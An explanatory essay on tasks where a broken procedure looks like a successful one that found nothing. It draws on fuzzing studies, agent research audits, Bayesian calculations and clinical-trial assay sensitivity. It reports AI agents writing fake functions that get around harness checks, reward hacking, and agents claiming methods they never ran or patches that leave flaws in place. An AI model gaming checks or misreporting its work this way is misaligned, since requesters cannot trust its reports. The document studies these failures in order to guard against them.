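# Tasks where a broken solution still produces the answer the requester hoped for

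## Which tasks look the same when they fail as when they succeed?

In a silent-failure task, a procedure that did not work returns the same output as one that worked and found nothing. Bug-hunting in software is a common example. Suppose a company asks an AI agent whether a code library (a package of ready-made functions that other programs use) has a memory bug, a flaw that lets a program read or overwrite memory it should not touch. The agent writes a test program that should feed random inputs to the library until something crashes, but by mistake the program never calls the library. It runs for an hour, nothing crashes, and the agent reports "no bug found". A correct test of a sound library would have produced the same report. The company was hoping for that answer and has no particular reason to read the test program.

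*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model and a surrounding layer of software that supplies files, tools and the means to run code. The person who gave the agent the job often sees little besides its final report.

The library example is invented, but similar failures happen in practice. Programmers call the random-input technique fuzzing. In *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025), Yang, Zhang and colleagues had four language models write fuzzing programs for 85 functions in open-source projects. When a model could not find the right functions to call, it sometimes wrote fake ones into the test program, which then compiled, ran and passed the usual checks. Given little information about the project, GPT-5-Mini produced 56 passing programs, 10 of which contained fakes, and DeepSeek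 V3.2 produced 61, 24 of which contained fakes. The team then added a check that rejects any program containing a fake copy of the target function, and fuzzed a larger set of functions for an hour each. Even so, 12.5% of the programs from the team's improved system never reached the function they were meant to test, compared with 18.4% for the best existing system.

Those models all date from 2025, but Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) still found the problem with a newer one in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*. They built a system that tests its own fuzzing programs before using them. When they switched off that testing, 12 of 100 programs compiled and ran but never reached their target.

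### Loud and silent failure

Failure is easy to see in many tasks. If a programmer asks for code that compiles and the code has a syntax error, the compiler stops and reports an error. Mathematicians can now check proofs in a similar way by rewriting them as code for Lean, a proof-checking language, where a small trusted core of the software checks them. De Moura (2026) notes in *Lean* that other people can also export a proof and check it independently. An agent that returns an empty file when asked to prove a theorem has clearly not proved it.

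Agents are much more likely to notice a failed tool call when the tool returns an explicit error than when it returns a plausible but wrong value. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models through 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, and broke one tool call in each run. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so the 58.8% figure overstates how well they detect wrong values. For two models, Kraishan added an instruction to check every result, but this did not change the detection rate.

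A wrong number can be noticeable, since a fuel reading, for example, may exceed the size of the tank. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) count such cases as silent failures too. They use the term for any failure of which the user or the agent is unaware, and they found 91 in an audit of 15 scientific tools. A silent-failure task in the narrower sense is harder to catch, because the broken run gives the same answer that a working run would give if there were nothing to find.

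Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, base an argument about research on a similar contrast between programming and data analysis. An agent writing software can check each draft against a specification and tests, and a wrong draft usually breaks, so each round of running and fixing removes wrong programs. A data analysis has no such built-in test. The agent can change which people it leaves out, which variables it adjusts for or how it defines the outcome, and every version will run and produce a number. Only a new experiment could refute a wrong conclusion, and an agent working on an existing dataset cannot perform one. More rounds of analysis therefore tend to add plausible conclusions rather than remove wrong ones.

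In one demonstration, two agents analyzed the same US health survey. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, the other to find no link, and both had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend. The first agent reported that each extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D went with a score 0.045 points lower on a depression questionnaire (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068 lower, p = 0.0006). The second reported no association, with a score 0.005 points higher for the same increase in vitamin D (interval 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher, p = 0.855).

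Fa and Culjak present these as conflicting conclusions, and as headlines they are. As numbers they conflict less. On the first agent's scale of 10 nmol/L, the second agent's interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes −0.045. The second analysis was simply too imprecise to exclude the effect that the first one reported. "No association" is what it would have printed if the association did not exist, and also what it could easily print if the association existed and was tiny. A reader who hoped for no association would have little reason to do the conversion. (This is one dataset and one pair of agents, so it shows that the thing can happen and gives no rate.)

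Fa and Culjak also separate software from science too sharply. The test program in the library example is software, and it compiled and ran. Running a program exposes only mistakes that change something the tests check, and a fuzzing program that never reaches its target changes nothing they check. Whether a failure looks like success depends on the output the mistake would produce, which varies from task to task within both fields.

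One proposed remedy is to require a serious attempt to refute every claim made with an agent's help, since agents make refutations easier to attempt, just as they make analyses easier to produce. This seems right, but someone whose attempt was broken would also report that they tried to refute the claim and could not.

### Five forms

The table lists five forms of the problem. In the table, an exploit is code that uses a security flaw to attack a system. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A baseline is the existing method that researchers compare a new one against.

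| Form | Example | What comes back if the procedure never ran |
|---|---|---|
| Report of absence | "Does this library have a memory bug?" | "No bug found" |
| Refutation or null result | "Does this change to the training method help?" | "No difference", because the change never took effect |
| Repair judged by a symptom disappearing | "Patch the program so that this exploit fails" | "The exploit no longer works", because the exploit script did not start |
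| Request that the agent should decline | A benchmark task that asks for something harmful | An empty reply, which the scoring rule counts as a refusal |
| Comparison won because the other side was broken | "Does our method beat the baseline?" | "Yes", because the baseline crashed and scored zero |

The clearest case is a report that nothing was found, and Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, examined how one kind of these reports reaches users. They sent queries to commercial data services. One people-search service returned 28,417 results for the job level "vp" and none for "vice_president". It did not recognise the second term, but its response gave no sign of this and carried the same success code as the first. The team then gave twelve models questions containing this kind of trap. In 94 runs, the agent ended up with no rows. It told the user that no such records existed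 in 41% of those runs, sometimes with a hedge, and made up a figure in 12%. Eleven agents tried another word first, but none found one that the service accepted. The team chose the questions because they contained a trap, so these rates do not show how often users encounter one. The team also discloses that it is affiliated with the company whose platform it used for the queries.

In a refutation or a null result (a finding of no effect or no difference), the broken part may be several steps away from the conclusion. Fei and colleagues ran agents through 800 research projects, from first idea to written report, and found that many failures leave no trace in the report. For example, an agent may describe a method that it never ran, according to its logs. If the report says the method "had no effect", that sentence reads the same whether or not the agent ran it.

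Repairs go wrong either because the retest breaks, as in the table, or because the repair leaves the underlying fault in place. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines 170 confirmed cases in which agents' code failed to meet the task's security aim but showed no visible sign of failure. The agents often renamed variables or added a length check but left the dangerous call unchanged.

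When an agent should decline a request, doing nothing is the right answer, so an agent whose tools all crashed gets the same mark as one that understood the request and refused it. Some researchers therefore run an agent that does nothing to see how many points it scores.

Comparisons fit the definition a little less neatly. The broken part is the baseline, and it returns a low score rather than the "nothing" that a broken search returns. But a working but weak baseline would also score low, and the people who ran the comparison wanted a low score. They have usually spent far more time on their own method, so they can easily miss a fault in the baseline.

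### Why the requester's hope matters

Someone may still discover a silent failure if they dislike the answer enough to recheck the work. When the answer is welcome, they also lack that reason to check.

The statistician Andrew Gelman co-wrote a 2008 paper which found that Democratic candidates in the United States could win more votes by moving slightly to the right on economic policy. Five years later, an undergraduate tried to replicate it and discovered that one variable had the wrong sign. In *Fooling Ourselves* (Nuzzo, 2015), Gelman says that coding errors often give ridiculous results, which lead the researcher to look for the cause, but this one gave results that "seemed perfectly reasonable". Nuzzo uses the term "asymmetric attention" for researchers' habit of checking surprising results closely and accepting expected ones.

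In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004) recorded 12 meetings in three molecular biology laboratories and counted 417 experimental results, of which 223 contradicted the scientists' predictions. For 196 of these, the scientists first blamed the method, for example a wrong incubation temperature. They followed up 154 of them with further experiments, and in 84 cases the unexpected result recurred. The scientists then mostly began to revise the theory. When a result matched a prediction, they typically went straight to the next planned experiment.

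In interviews, the scientists pointed out that methods in their field often go wrong, so a surprising result is a fair reason to suspect the method. But these methods will also sometimes go wrong when the result comes out as predicted, and nobody in those laboratories was checking for errors then.

The laboratory study concerns what scientists expected rather than what they hoped for. The evidence on hope is thinner but points the same way. In a survey of 210 researchers reported in *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, 39.7% said they sometimes hoped for one result over another and 38.8% said they often did. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites experiments in which people judged a study's methods more harshly when they disliked its result. It also cites an analysis of scientific papers in which 96% of the statistical errors favoured the authors'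 hypothesis. Journals may account for part of this, since a paper is less likely to be published when an error spoils its result.

The same output can please one reader and annoy another. A software vendor who reads "no vulnerability found" can release the product, but an attacker who reads the same result has wasted a day and will want to know whether the scanner was working. Researchers who collect bug bounties, which are payments for each confirmed flaw, are also disappointed by that result. A sponsor paid Sheng and colleagues $120,000 for bugs found in one group of projects. On four of these projects, 14 of the team's fuzzing programs had run without a crash. A vendor might well have stopped there, but the team ran the programs again with better starting inputs and found five more real bugs.

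### Neither cheating nor false alarms

These failures don't require cheating. Li and colleagues write of the misunderstood database query that "the model has done nothing wrong", and people make the same kind of mistake without AI. Sheng and colleagues audited 586 fuzzing programs that open-source projects were already using, and found that one for the encryption library OpenSSL called the library's functions in the wrong order. Once they corrected the order, the program exposed a memory bug that had been in OpenSSL for over 25 years.

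Agents can also make honest mistakes when checking their own work. *Into the Unknown* (2026) analyzed 64 submissions from agents working on open research problems and found that agents often took a limited check as proof that the whole task was complete. One agent wrote a program to confirm that all its experiments had run. The program took its list of experiments from the script that launched them instead of the original plan, so it didn't check for experiments that the script had left out.

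Deliberate cheating overlaps with this problem. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises its score without doing the work the score should measure, and a task that gives full marks for "nothing found" makes this easy. The fake functions in the study by Yang and colleagues are a borderline case. The team describes the models as getting around the checks, but a model that fills a gap with a placeholder would write much the same code. The difference matters little to the person reading the report, because checking that the test reached the real function catches both.

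False alarms, which report something that is not there, are the opposite error and are common in fuzzing. Sheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to 94% of crash reports were false. When they contacted the maintainers of 50 open-source projects about AI-written tests, 58% never replied and 10% refused outright. False reports from earlier tools were a main worry among those who answered. But a false alarm gets corrected, though this takes somebody's time, because a maintainer who receives a crash report has to look for the crash. Of the 53 faulty fuzzing programs the audit found, 14 had been producing false crashes.

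## How much does a result of "nothing found" tell you?

"Nothing found" should usually lower the estimated chance that the thing is there. How much depends on how likely the thing was beforehand, how often a working procedure would find it, and how likely the procedure is to be broken.

In the library example, let p be the chance, before any test, that the library has a memory bug. Let s be the sensitivity, the probability that a working procedure finds the bug when there is one. Let b be the chance that the procedure is broken in a way that makes it always report "nothing". Suppose the procedure never raises a false alarm and is no more likely to be broken when the library has a bug than when it doesn't.

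If the bug is there, the report can come back empty because the procedure is broken, or because it works but misses the bug:

P(nothing | present) = b + (1 − b)(1 − s)

If there is no bug, broken and working procedures both report nothing:

P(nothing | absent) = 1

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance that the bug is there after all:

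P(present | nothing) = p[b + (1 − b)(1 − s)] / (p[b + (1 − b)(1 − s)] + 1 − p)

To illustrate the formula, suppose 300 of 1,000 libraries have a bug (p = 0.3) and a procedure finds 90% of bugs when it works (s = 0.9). If it always works, it misses 30 bugs and correctly reports nothing for the 700 sound libraries. Of the 730 empty reports, 30 are wrong, so a library with an empty report has a 4.1% chance of having a bug.

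If 30% of the test programs are broken (b = 0.3), 90 of the 300 libraries with a bug get a broken program, which finds nothing. The other 210 get a working one, which misses 21 of the bugs. There are now 811 empty reports, 111 of them wrong, so a library with an empty report has a 13.7% chance of containing a bug.

A b of 0.3 is moderately higher than the rates measured for fuzzing. If b is instead 12.5%, the failure rate of Yang and colleagues' improved system, and the other numbers stay the same, the chance that a bug remains is 8.3%, twice the chance for a procedure that certainly works.

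An empty report is also weak evidence that the program is broken. Broken programs produced 300 of the 811 empty reports, so an empty report raises the chance of breakage from 30% to 37%. Broken programs also account for 90 of the 111 missed bugs. Someone who wants to lower the 13.7% chance that an empty report missed a bug should therefore check whether the program works before trying to make it more sensitive.

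*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) splits scientific risk estimates in much the same way. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

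The same split applies to the library. If the program was broken, its report carries no information and the chance of a bug is still 30%. If it worked, the chance is 4.1%. Weighting these by the updated chances that the program was broken (37%) or worked (63%) gives 13.7% again.

### Why running it again does not help

Repeating the test after a doubtful result helps if the procedure works but missed the bug, because a second run may catch it. If each working run has an independent 90% chance of finding the bug, a second empty run lowers the chance that a bug remains from 13.7% to 11.6%. Further runs barely lower it. Even with perfect sensitivity (s = 1), it would be 11.4%, because rerunning a program that never calls the library still doesn't test the library.

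A second procedure whose faults are unrelated to the first's is much more informative. If it has the same s and b, two empty reports leave a 5.5% chance of a bug. Ord and colleagues likewise recommend a second, independent argument, since two arguments are less likely to both be flawed than either one is alone.

Independence is hard to get, though. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. Using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. Two AI agents built on the same language model probably share more mistakes than two human teams do.

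### What a positive control adds

A positive control is a case known to contain the effect, which someone runs through the same procedure to show that it can be detected. For the library, this could be a copy with a known memory bug. Suppose a working procedure finds the known bug 95% of the time and a broken one finds it 10% of the time. (A broken procedure can pass if the control doesn't touch the broken part. For example, the agent may have written the call correctly for the copy and wrongly for the real library.)

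Before the control, 30% of procedures are broken and 70% work. Broken procedures that pass make up 0.3 × 0.10 = 3% of the total, and working procedures that pass make up 0.7 × 0.95 = 66.5%. So 3 / 69.5, or about 4.3%, of the procedures that pass are broken. With b at 4.3%, the chance of a bug after an empty report on the real library is 5.6%, not far above the 4.1% for a procedure that certainly works. With an easier control that 60% of broken procedures passed, the chance of a bug would be 11.1%.

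When a procedure fails the control, the chance that it is broken rises to 89%. Its empty report on the real library then lowers the chance of a bug only from 30% to 27.8%, so the report is close to worthless.

The table repeats the calculation for libraries that were less or more likely to have a bug to begin with. Each entry is the chance that a bug remains after one empty report, with s = 0.9 unless otherwise stated.

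| Procedure | Prior chance 5% | Prior chance 30% | Prior chance 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly works | 0.5% | 4.1% | 18.9% |
| 30% chance of being broken | 1.9% | 13.7% | 46.3% |
| Same, with perfect sensitivity when it works | 1.6% | 11.4% | 41.2% |
| Same as the second row, after passing the control | 0.7% | 5.6% | 24.5% |
| Same as the second row, after failing the control | 4.5% | 27.8% | 67.7% |

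### Where the numbers come from

The prior matters a great deal, and people often leave it out. *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996) gives an example with 10,000 programs, of which 200 are fault-free. A faulty program has a 5% chance of passing the test series, so 490 of the 9,800 faulty programs will pass, along with the 200 fault-free ones. A program that passes therefore has a 200/690, or 29%, chance of being fault-free, not the 95% that someone might infer if they ignored the prior.

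That example assumes the tests work. If the test equipment were also broken for 30% of the programs and passed all of them, 3,283 faulty programs would pass, and the 29% would fall to under 6%.

Bertolino and Strigini also derive a formula for a program that has passed T tests. It matches the one above with b = 0, except that (1 − t)^T replaces 1 − s, where t is the chance that a single test exposes a faulty program. When t is tiny, even a long series of passes is nearly uninformative. If a program has a 10% chance of being perfect and t is one in 10,000, 1,000 passed tests raise that chance only to about 11%.

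They raise the possibility that a long run of passed tests means "that the testing procedure is ineffective", and they allow for a checker that sometimes accepts wrong output. But they account for such a checker by lowering t, which treats each miss as independent, so with enough tests the remaining chance of a fault still goes to zero. A checker that looks at the wrong output will miss the fault every time, and no value of t above zero describes that case. The formula for silent failures therefore needs b as a separate term.

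Estimating b is harder than estimating s, because a procedure's record of finding things in the past is little evidence that someone set it up correctly today. Ord and colleagues face the same difficulty with scientific arguments and start from retractions. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. They treat this as a lower bound on serious error, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in roughly 11% of statistical results, largely from rounding and copying. Many of those errors would not have hidden an effect, so neither figure is an estimate of b. Still, the figures suggest that it is rarely safe to set b at zero, even for careful human work.

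### No failures in many trials

Doctors and engineers often have a long series of trials in which nothing went wrong, and want to know how common the bad event could still be. Suppose it happens with probability r in each trial, independently of the others. The chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05

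Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is about −r, so r is about 3/n. If no patient out of 300 had a complication, the complication rate is probably below 1%.

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for doctors in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published reports on keyhole operations to remove the appendix or gallbladder. None of the reports included an injury to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the risk still ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on how many patients each report covered.

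Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, studied the same problem for software. Their formulas combine random test results with a prior for the program's failure probability and information about which inputs it will receive, so an engineer can revise the estimate if the program's use changes. In the simplest version, every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely before testing, and the expected failure probability after n tests without a failure is 1/(n + 2). For 1,000 tests that is about 0.1%, compared with an upper bound of 0.3% from the rule of three.

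*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting advice when no events have occurred. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 0.05% for the same 1,000 tests, half the figure above. The paper recommends using whatever real information is available instead of such priors.

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a real test based on such calculations. The owner of a nuclear reactor wanted to show that its shutdown software failed less than once in 1,000 demands. Claiming this with 99% confidence required the software to handle 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure. Littlewood and Wright point out that if testers repeat the whole test after every failure, the software will eventually pass, even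 if nobody fixes anything. Software with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 1% chance of passing each time, so it has a 63% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts. A requester who sees only the successful test can't tell how many failed tests came before it.

Both the rule of three and the approach of Miller and colleagues assume that failures are detected, because they count a trial as free of failures when nobody recorded one. In the reactor test, the parties agreed that they could judge correctly whether the software had handled each emergency. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing evidence on the harms of treatments, advises readers who see "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients.

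If staff notice only one in ten complications, the upper bound becomes 30/n instead of 3/n. If there is a chance b that the monitoring is broken and records nothing, the chance of an empty record is b + (1 − b)(1 − r)^n, which never falls below b, however large n is. So if b is more than 5%, there is no 95% upper bound, because the record would be empty more than 5% of the time even if every patient had a complication. With b = 0.3, the highest possible confidence is 70%.

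Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1992) similarly show, in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment*, that the usual calculation of software reliability is too optimistic when some failures go unnoticed. They also show that more testing may not raise confidence to the desired level unless the engineer makes very strong assumptions about how well the tests detect errors. They think these assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice.

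A small doubt about a claim can also matter more than the claim itself. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. In the worst case, the system fails once in 1,000 demands if the expert is right and every time if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then about 1.1%, eleven times the claimed limit. This is deliberately pessimistic, since few systems fail every time, but a detector that never ran gives no reason to rule out total failure.

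### Noise can hide a real effect

A procedure can also run as planned and find nothing because its measurements are too noisy. Suppose researchers want to know whether people who sleep longer have better memories, and the true correlation is 0.4, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They measure sleep with a questionnaire and memory with a short test. Each has a reliability of 0.5, which means half of the variation in people's scores reflects real differences and half is random error.

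If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, the correlation that the researchers can expect to see is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the reliabilities:

0.4 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.2

Statisticians call this attenuation. It matters because researchers choose their sample size to reach a target statistical power, the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size. For a correlation of 0.4, a sample of 47 people gives 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. If the researchers forget that measurement error will reduce the correlation to 0.2, the same sample gives them only about 27% power. They would need 194 people to reach 80%.

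Power plays the same part here as sensitivity did for the library. A significance test gives a false positive in 5% of studies where there is no effect, so P(nothing | absent) is 0.95 instead of 1. If the prior chance that the correlation exists is 30%, a null result from the study as planned would have lowered it to about 8%. The null result from the actual study lowers it only to about 25%. Nothing in the study broke down, and the researchers may have reported it honestly, but its result barely changes the odds.

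### When errors do not push towards zero

*Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*, which covers research on diet and disease, explains that in one common case, purely random error in a single measured exposure, the error always shrinks the estimated effect. It lowers the power of the test but does not produce extra false positives. If all errors shrank effects, a researcher who found an effect could ignore measurement error, and one who found nothing would know which way to correct, but not all errors do.

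The rule fails when the analysis adjusts for something else that was also measured badly. Suppose coffee has no effect on lung cancer, but smokers drink more coffee. A study that adjusts for accurately measured smoking will find no link between coffee and cancer, but if it measures smoking poorly, the adjustment is incomplete and coffee appears to cause cancer. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* adds that even unrelated errors in the exposure and the outcome are not guaranteed to weaken a true effect, though they often do.

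Errors can also depend on the outcome. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* distinguishes errors that are equally likely in sick and healthy people, which usually push results towards zero, from errors that are more likely in one group. For example, people with a disease may search their memories harder for possible causes and so report more exposures than healthy people who had just as many.

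Errors that two measurements share can make unrelated things look correlated. In the sleep study, someone in a bad mood might underestimate their sleep and do badly on the memory test. If the random errors in the two measures had a correlation of 0.5, the measured correlation would be 0.25 even if sleep and memory were unrelated.

Researchers also disagree about how measurement error affects the results of studies selected for having found something. Loken and Gelman's *Measurement error and the replication crisis* rejects the assumption that it always reduces effect sizes. Replication Index's *Loken and Gelman are still wrong* (2023) replies that their simulation confuses measurement error with sampling error, which comes from chance in who ends up in the study, and that random measurement error does tend to shrink effects.

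The two positions are easier to reconcile than that title suggests. Measurement error shrinks the average result, while selecting significant results inflates the ones that people get to read about. In a study of 20 people, a correlation has to be at least 0.44 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.4 and noise shrinks it to 0.2, the average result across all such studies will be close to 0.2, but every positive result that reaches significance will be above 0.4. Someone who sees only the null results gets the opposite distortion, because those correlations all fell short of 0.44.

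## What makes a null result believable in the experimental sciences?

Researchers often report a statistically nonsignificant result as if it showed no effect. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins, the drug octreotide and an injection that closes the vein. A calculation in the trial's own report suggested it needed 1,800 patients, but the researchers studied only 100. Even if the treatments had differed by as much as the researchers thought worthwhile, the trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result. Two identical treatments would also produce one about 5% of the time, so the null result was almost worthless as evidence that the treatments were equally effective. The researchers still concluded that they were, although the 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20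 percentage points.

Mistaking a nonsignificant result for proof of no effect can keep a good treatment from patients. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack found a significant effect, and doctors were slow to appreciate streptokinase, the best known of these drugs. Taken together, the trials showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%.

Researchers still often treat a non-significant test as evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, searched one social psychology journal and found the words "no effect" in 108 articles, almost all of which based the phrase on a non-significant test. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, count this among the most widespread misinterpretations in science. Some null results are believable, however. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* covers 43 null results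 from the 2015 volume of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, for which the evidence for "no effect" was strong on average but varied widely between results.

### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

An experiment can show that an effect is too small to matter, but not that it is exactly zero. Equivalence testing is a standard way to show that an effect is that small. Drug researchers developed it for cases such as showing that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

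In the simplest version, called two one-sided tests, the researcher first chooses the smallest difference that would matter, Δ. The first test checks whether the data are compatible with a true difference of −Δ or lower, and the second whether they are compatible with +Δ or higher. If the data rule out both, the true difference lies somewhere between the two bounds:

t(lower) = (observed difference + Δ) / standard error

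t(upper) = (observed difference − Δ) / standard error

Lakens works through a replication of an experiment in which people exposed to organic food had judged other people's morals more harshly. In the replication, 95 people in the control group gave an average score of 5.25 on a seven-point scale, and 89 people in the organic food group gave 5.22. The difference is 0.03 and its standard error is 0.132. With Δ set at 0.384 points, the results are:

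t(lower) = (0.03 + 0.384) / 0.132 = 3.14

t(upper) = (0.03 − 0.384) / 0.132 = −2.68

At the 5% level, the first has to be above 1.65 and the second below −1.65. Both pass, so the data rule out a difference of more than 0.384 points in either direction. A reader can check this from the 90% confidence interval, which runs from −0.19 to 0.25 and lies inside the bounds. (The replicators' rule for choosing Δ was to take the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. Lakens gives this as 0.48 standard deviations, which on these data is 0.43 points and not 0.384. The replication passes with either figure.)

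The octreotide trial would have failed such a test with a bound of, say, 15 percentage points. Its result was neither significantly different from zero nor close enough to zero to count as equivalent, which Lakens calls undetermined. Narrower bounds need larger samples. If the true effect is zero, a study needs 70 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of half a standard deviation, and 1,713 per group for a tenth of a standard deviation.

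A researcher who wants a null result can make one more likely by choosing a larger equivalence bound, Δ. Lakens recommends fixing Δ in advance. Where neither theory nor practice suggests a value, he proposes using the smallest effect that the researchers have the resources to study. This is practical, but researchers with little funding will then set wide bounds and can declare "equivalence" while a fairly large effect remains possible.

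The calculation also rests on a more basic assumption, that the experiment exposed people to the thing under study and measured their response. Suppose a software fault had shown the control material to everyone in the organic food experiment. The true difference between the groups would then be zero, whatever organic food does to people. With the same sample size and the same Δ, the broken experiment would pass the equivalence test about 79% of the time. With ten times as many participants, it would pass almost every time, which would make the wrong conclusion look more secure.

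### Why a careless drug trial can help its sponsor

FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The document is the American edition of ICH E10, a guideline that regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States share.

A trial without assay sensitivity tends to find no difference, and whether this hurts the sponsor depends on what the sponsor set out to show. Suppose 40% of patients with some illness recover without treatment, and 60% recover on the standard drug. A company runs a non-inferiority trial of a new drug that does nothing. It only has to show that its drug is not worse than the standard one by more than a set margin, here 10 percentage points.

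If all the patients take their pills, 60% recover on the standard drug and 40% on the new one. The gap is 20 points, and the new drug fails. But if only one patient in four takes the pills, recovery on the standard drug falls to 45%, while the new drug stays at 40%. The gap is now 5 points, and researchers running a large enough trial will conclude that the useless drug is "not worse".

The same carelessness would hurt a company trying to show that a good drug beats a placebo (a dummy pill), because it would shrink a 20-point advantage to 5. Such a company therefore works hard to get patients to take their pills and to enrol people who are likely to respond. E10 notes that the incentive to do so may be much weaker in a non-inferiority trial. Besides missed pills, it lists other things that can hide a difference between treatments, including patients who would have recovered anyway, patients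 who never had the disease, and other medicines that interfere with the drug. Doctors who know that every patient is on a drug that may work can also hide the difference without meaning to, because they may tend to read borderline blood pressures as normal.

Some kinds of sloppiness hurt the sponsor of a non-inferiority trial. Poor measurement adds scatter and widens the confidence interval, which makes it harder to rule out a difference as large as the margin. So carelessness helps the sponsor only when it pulls the two groups together more than it widens the interval. A company that believes its drug is better than the standard one also has good reason to run a careful trial.

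E10 requires two kinds of support for assay sensitivity in a non-inferiority trial. Earlier trials of similar design must have regularly shown that the standard drug works, and the new trial must have been run well enough to preserve that sensitivity. These correspond roughly to s and b in the formula for the library. E10 notes that nobody can fully judge how well a trial was run until it is over.

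The margin also cannot be larger than the smallest advantage over placebo that the standard drug has reliably shown in earlier trials, because a drug with no effect could then fall within it. For depression, anxiety, angina and several other conditions, effective drugs often fail to beat a placebo even in well-run trials. These drugs have no reliable minimum advantage, so a finding of "not worse" is not evidence that the new drug works.

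Adding a placebo group gives direct evidence of whether a trial could have detected an effect. In the example, the trial would show 40% recovery on placebo and 45% on the standard drug, rather than the 60% expected from earlier trials. A reader would see that something had gone wrong without knowing that the patients had skipped their pills. E10 applies the same reasoning to side effects. A trial meant to show that a drug does not cause a particular harm should ordinarily include another drug that does cause it, to show that the researchers would have noticed the harm.

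A placebo group would not catch, for example, a packing error that put the standard drug into the new drug's bottles. Both drug groups would beat the placebo by 20 points, and the trial would appear to have excellent assay sensitivity.

Including a placebo group also means withholding treatment from some patients. Under E10, this is generally inappropriate when an existing treatment prevents death or lasting injury, and the alternatives it lists include a short placebo period at the start of a longer trial. EFSPI (2024), a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, criticises the guideline as biased towards placebo controls and argues that its alternatives don't solve the ethical problem. It also says placebo trials are becoming harder to run because most areas of medicine now have effective treatments. That seems a fair objection to requiring placebos, but a trial without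 a placebo group still lacks the evidence that group would have given. The case for its assay sensitivity then rests on old trials and on how closely the new trial resembles them.

### Controls inside the measurement

Laboratory scientists can often put a known signal through the same equipment they use to look for an unknown one. The faults this exposes depend on where the known signal enters the equipment.

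A PCR test copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough of it to detect. A test for a virus can come back negative because the patient is not infected, or because the swab collected too little material, the laboratory lost the material while purifying it, or something in the sample blocked the copying. Many tests therefore look for a human gene as well, as the first COVID-19 test from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did. If the human gene shows up and the virus does not, the result is negative. If neither shows up, the laboratory reports an invalid result and repeats the test. Without the check for the human gene, this failure would have looked like good news for the patient.

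Detecting the human gene, which serves as the internal control, shows that the sample contained human material and that the copying worked, but not that the test still recognises the virus. In late 2020, a widely used test for three parts of the coronavirus stopped detecting one of them in samples of the Alpha variant, which had a small deletion there. Laboratories noticed because the other two parts still came up positive. A test that relied on the affected part alone would have missed those infections, although its internal control would still have come up positive.

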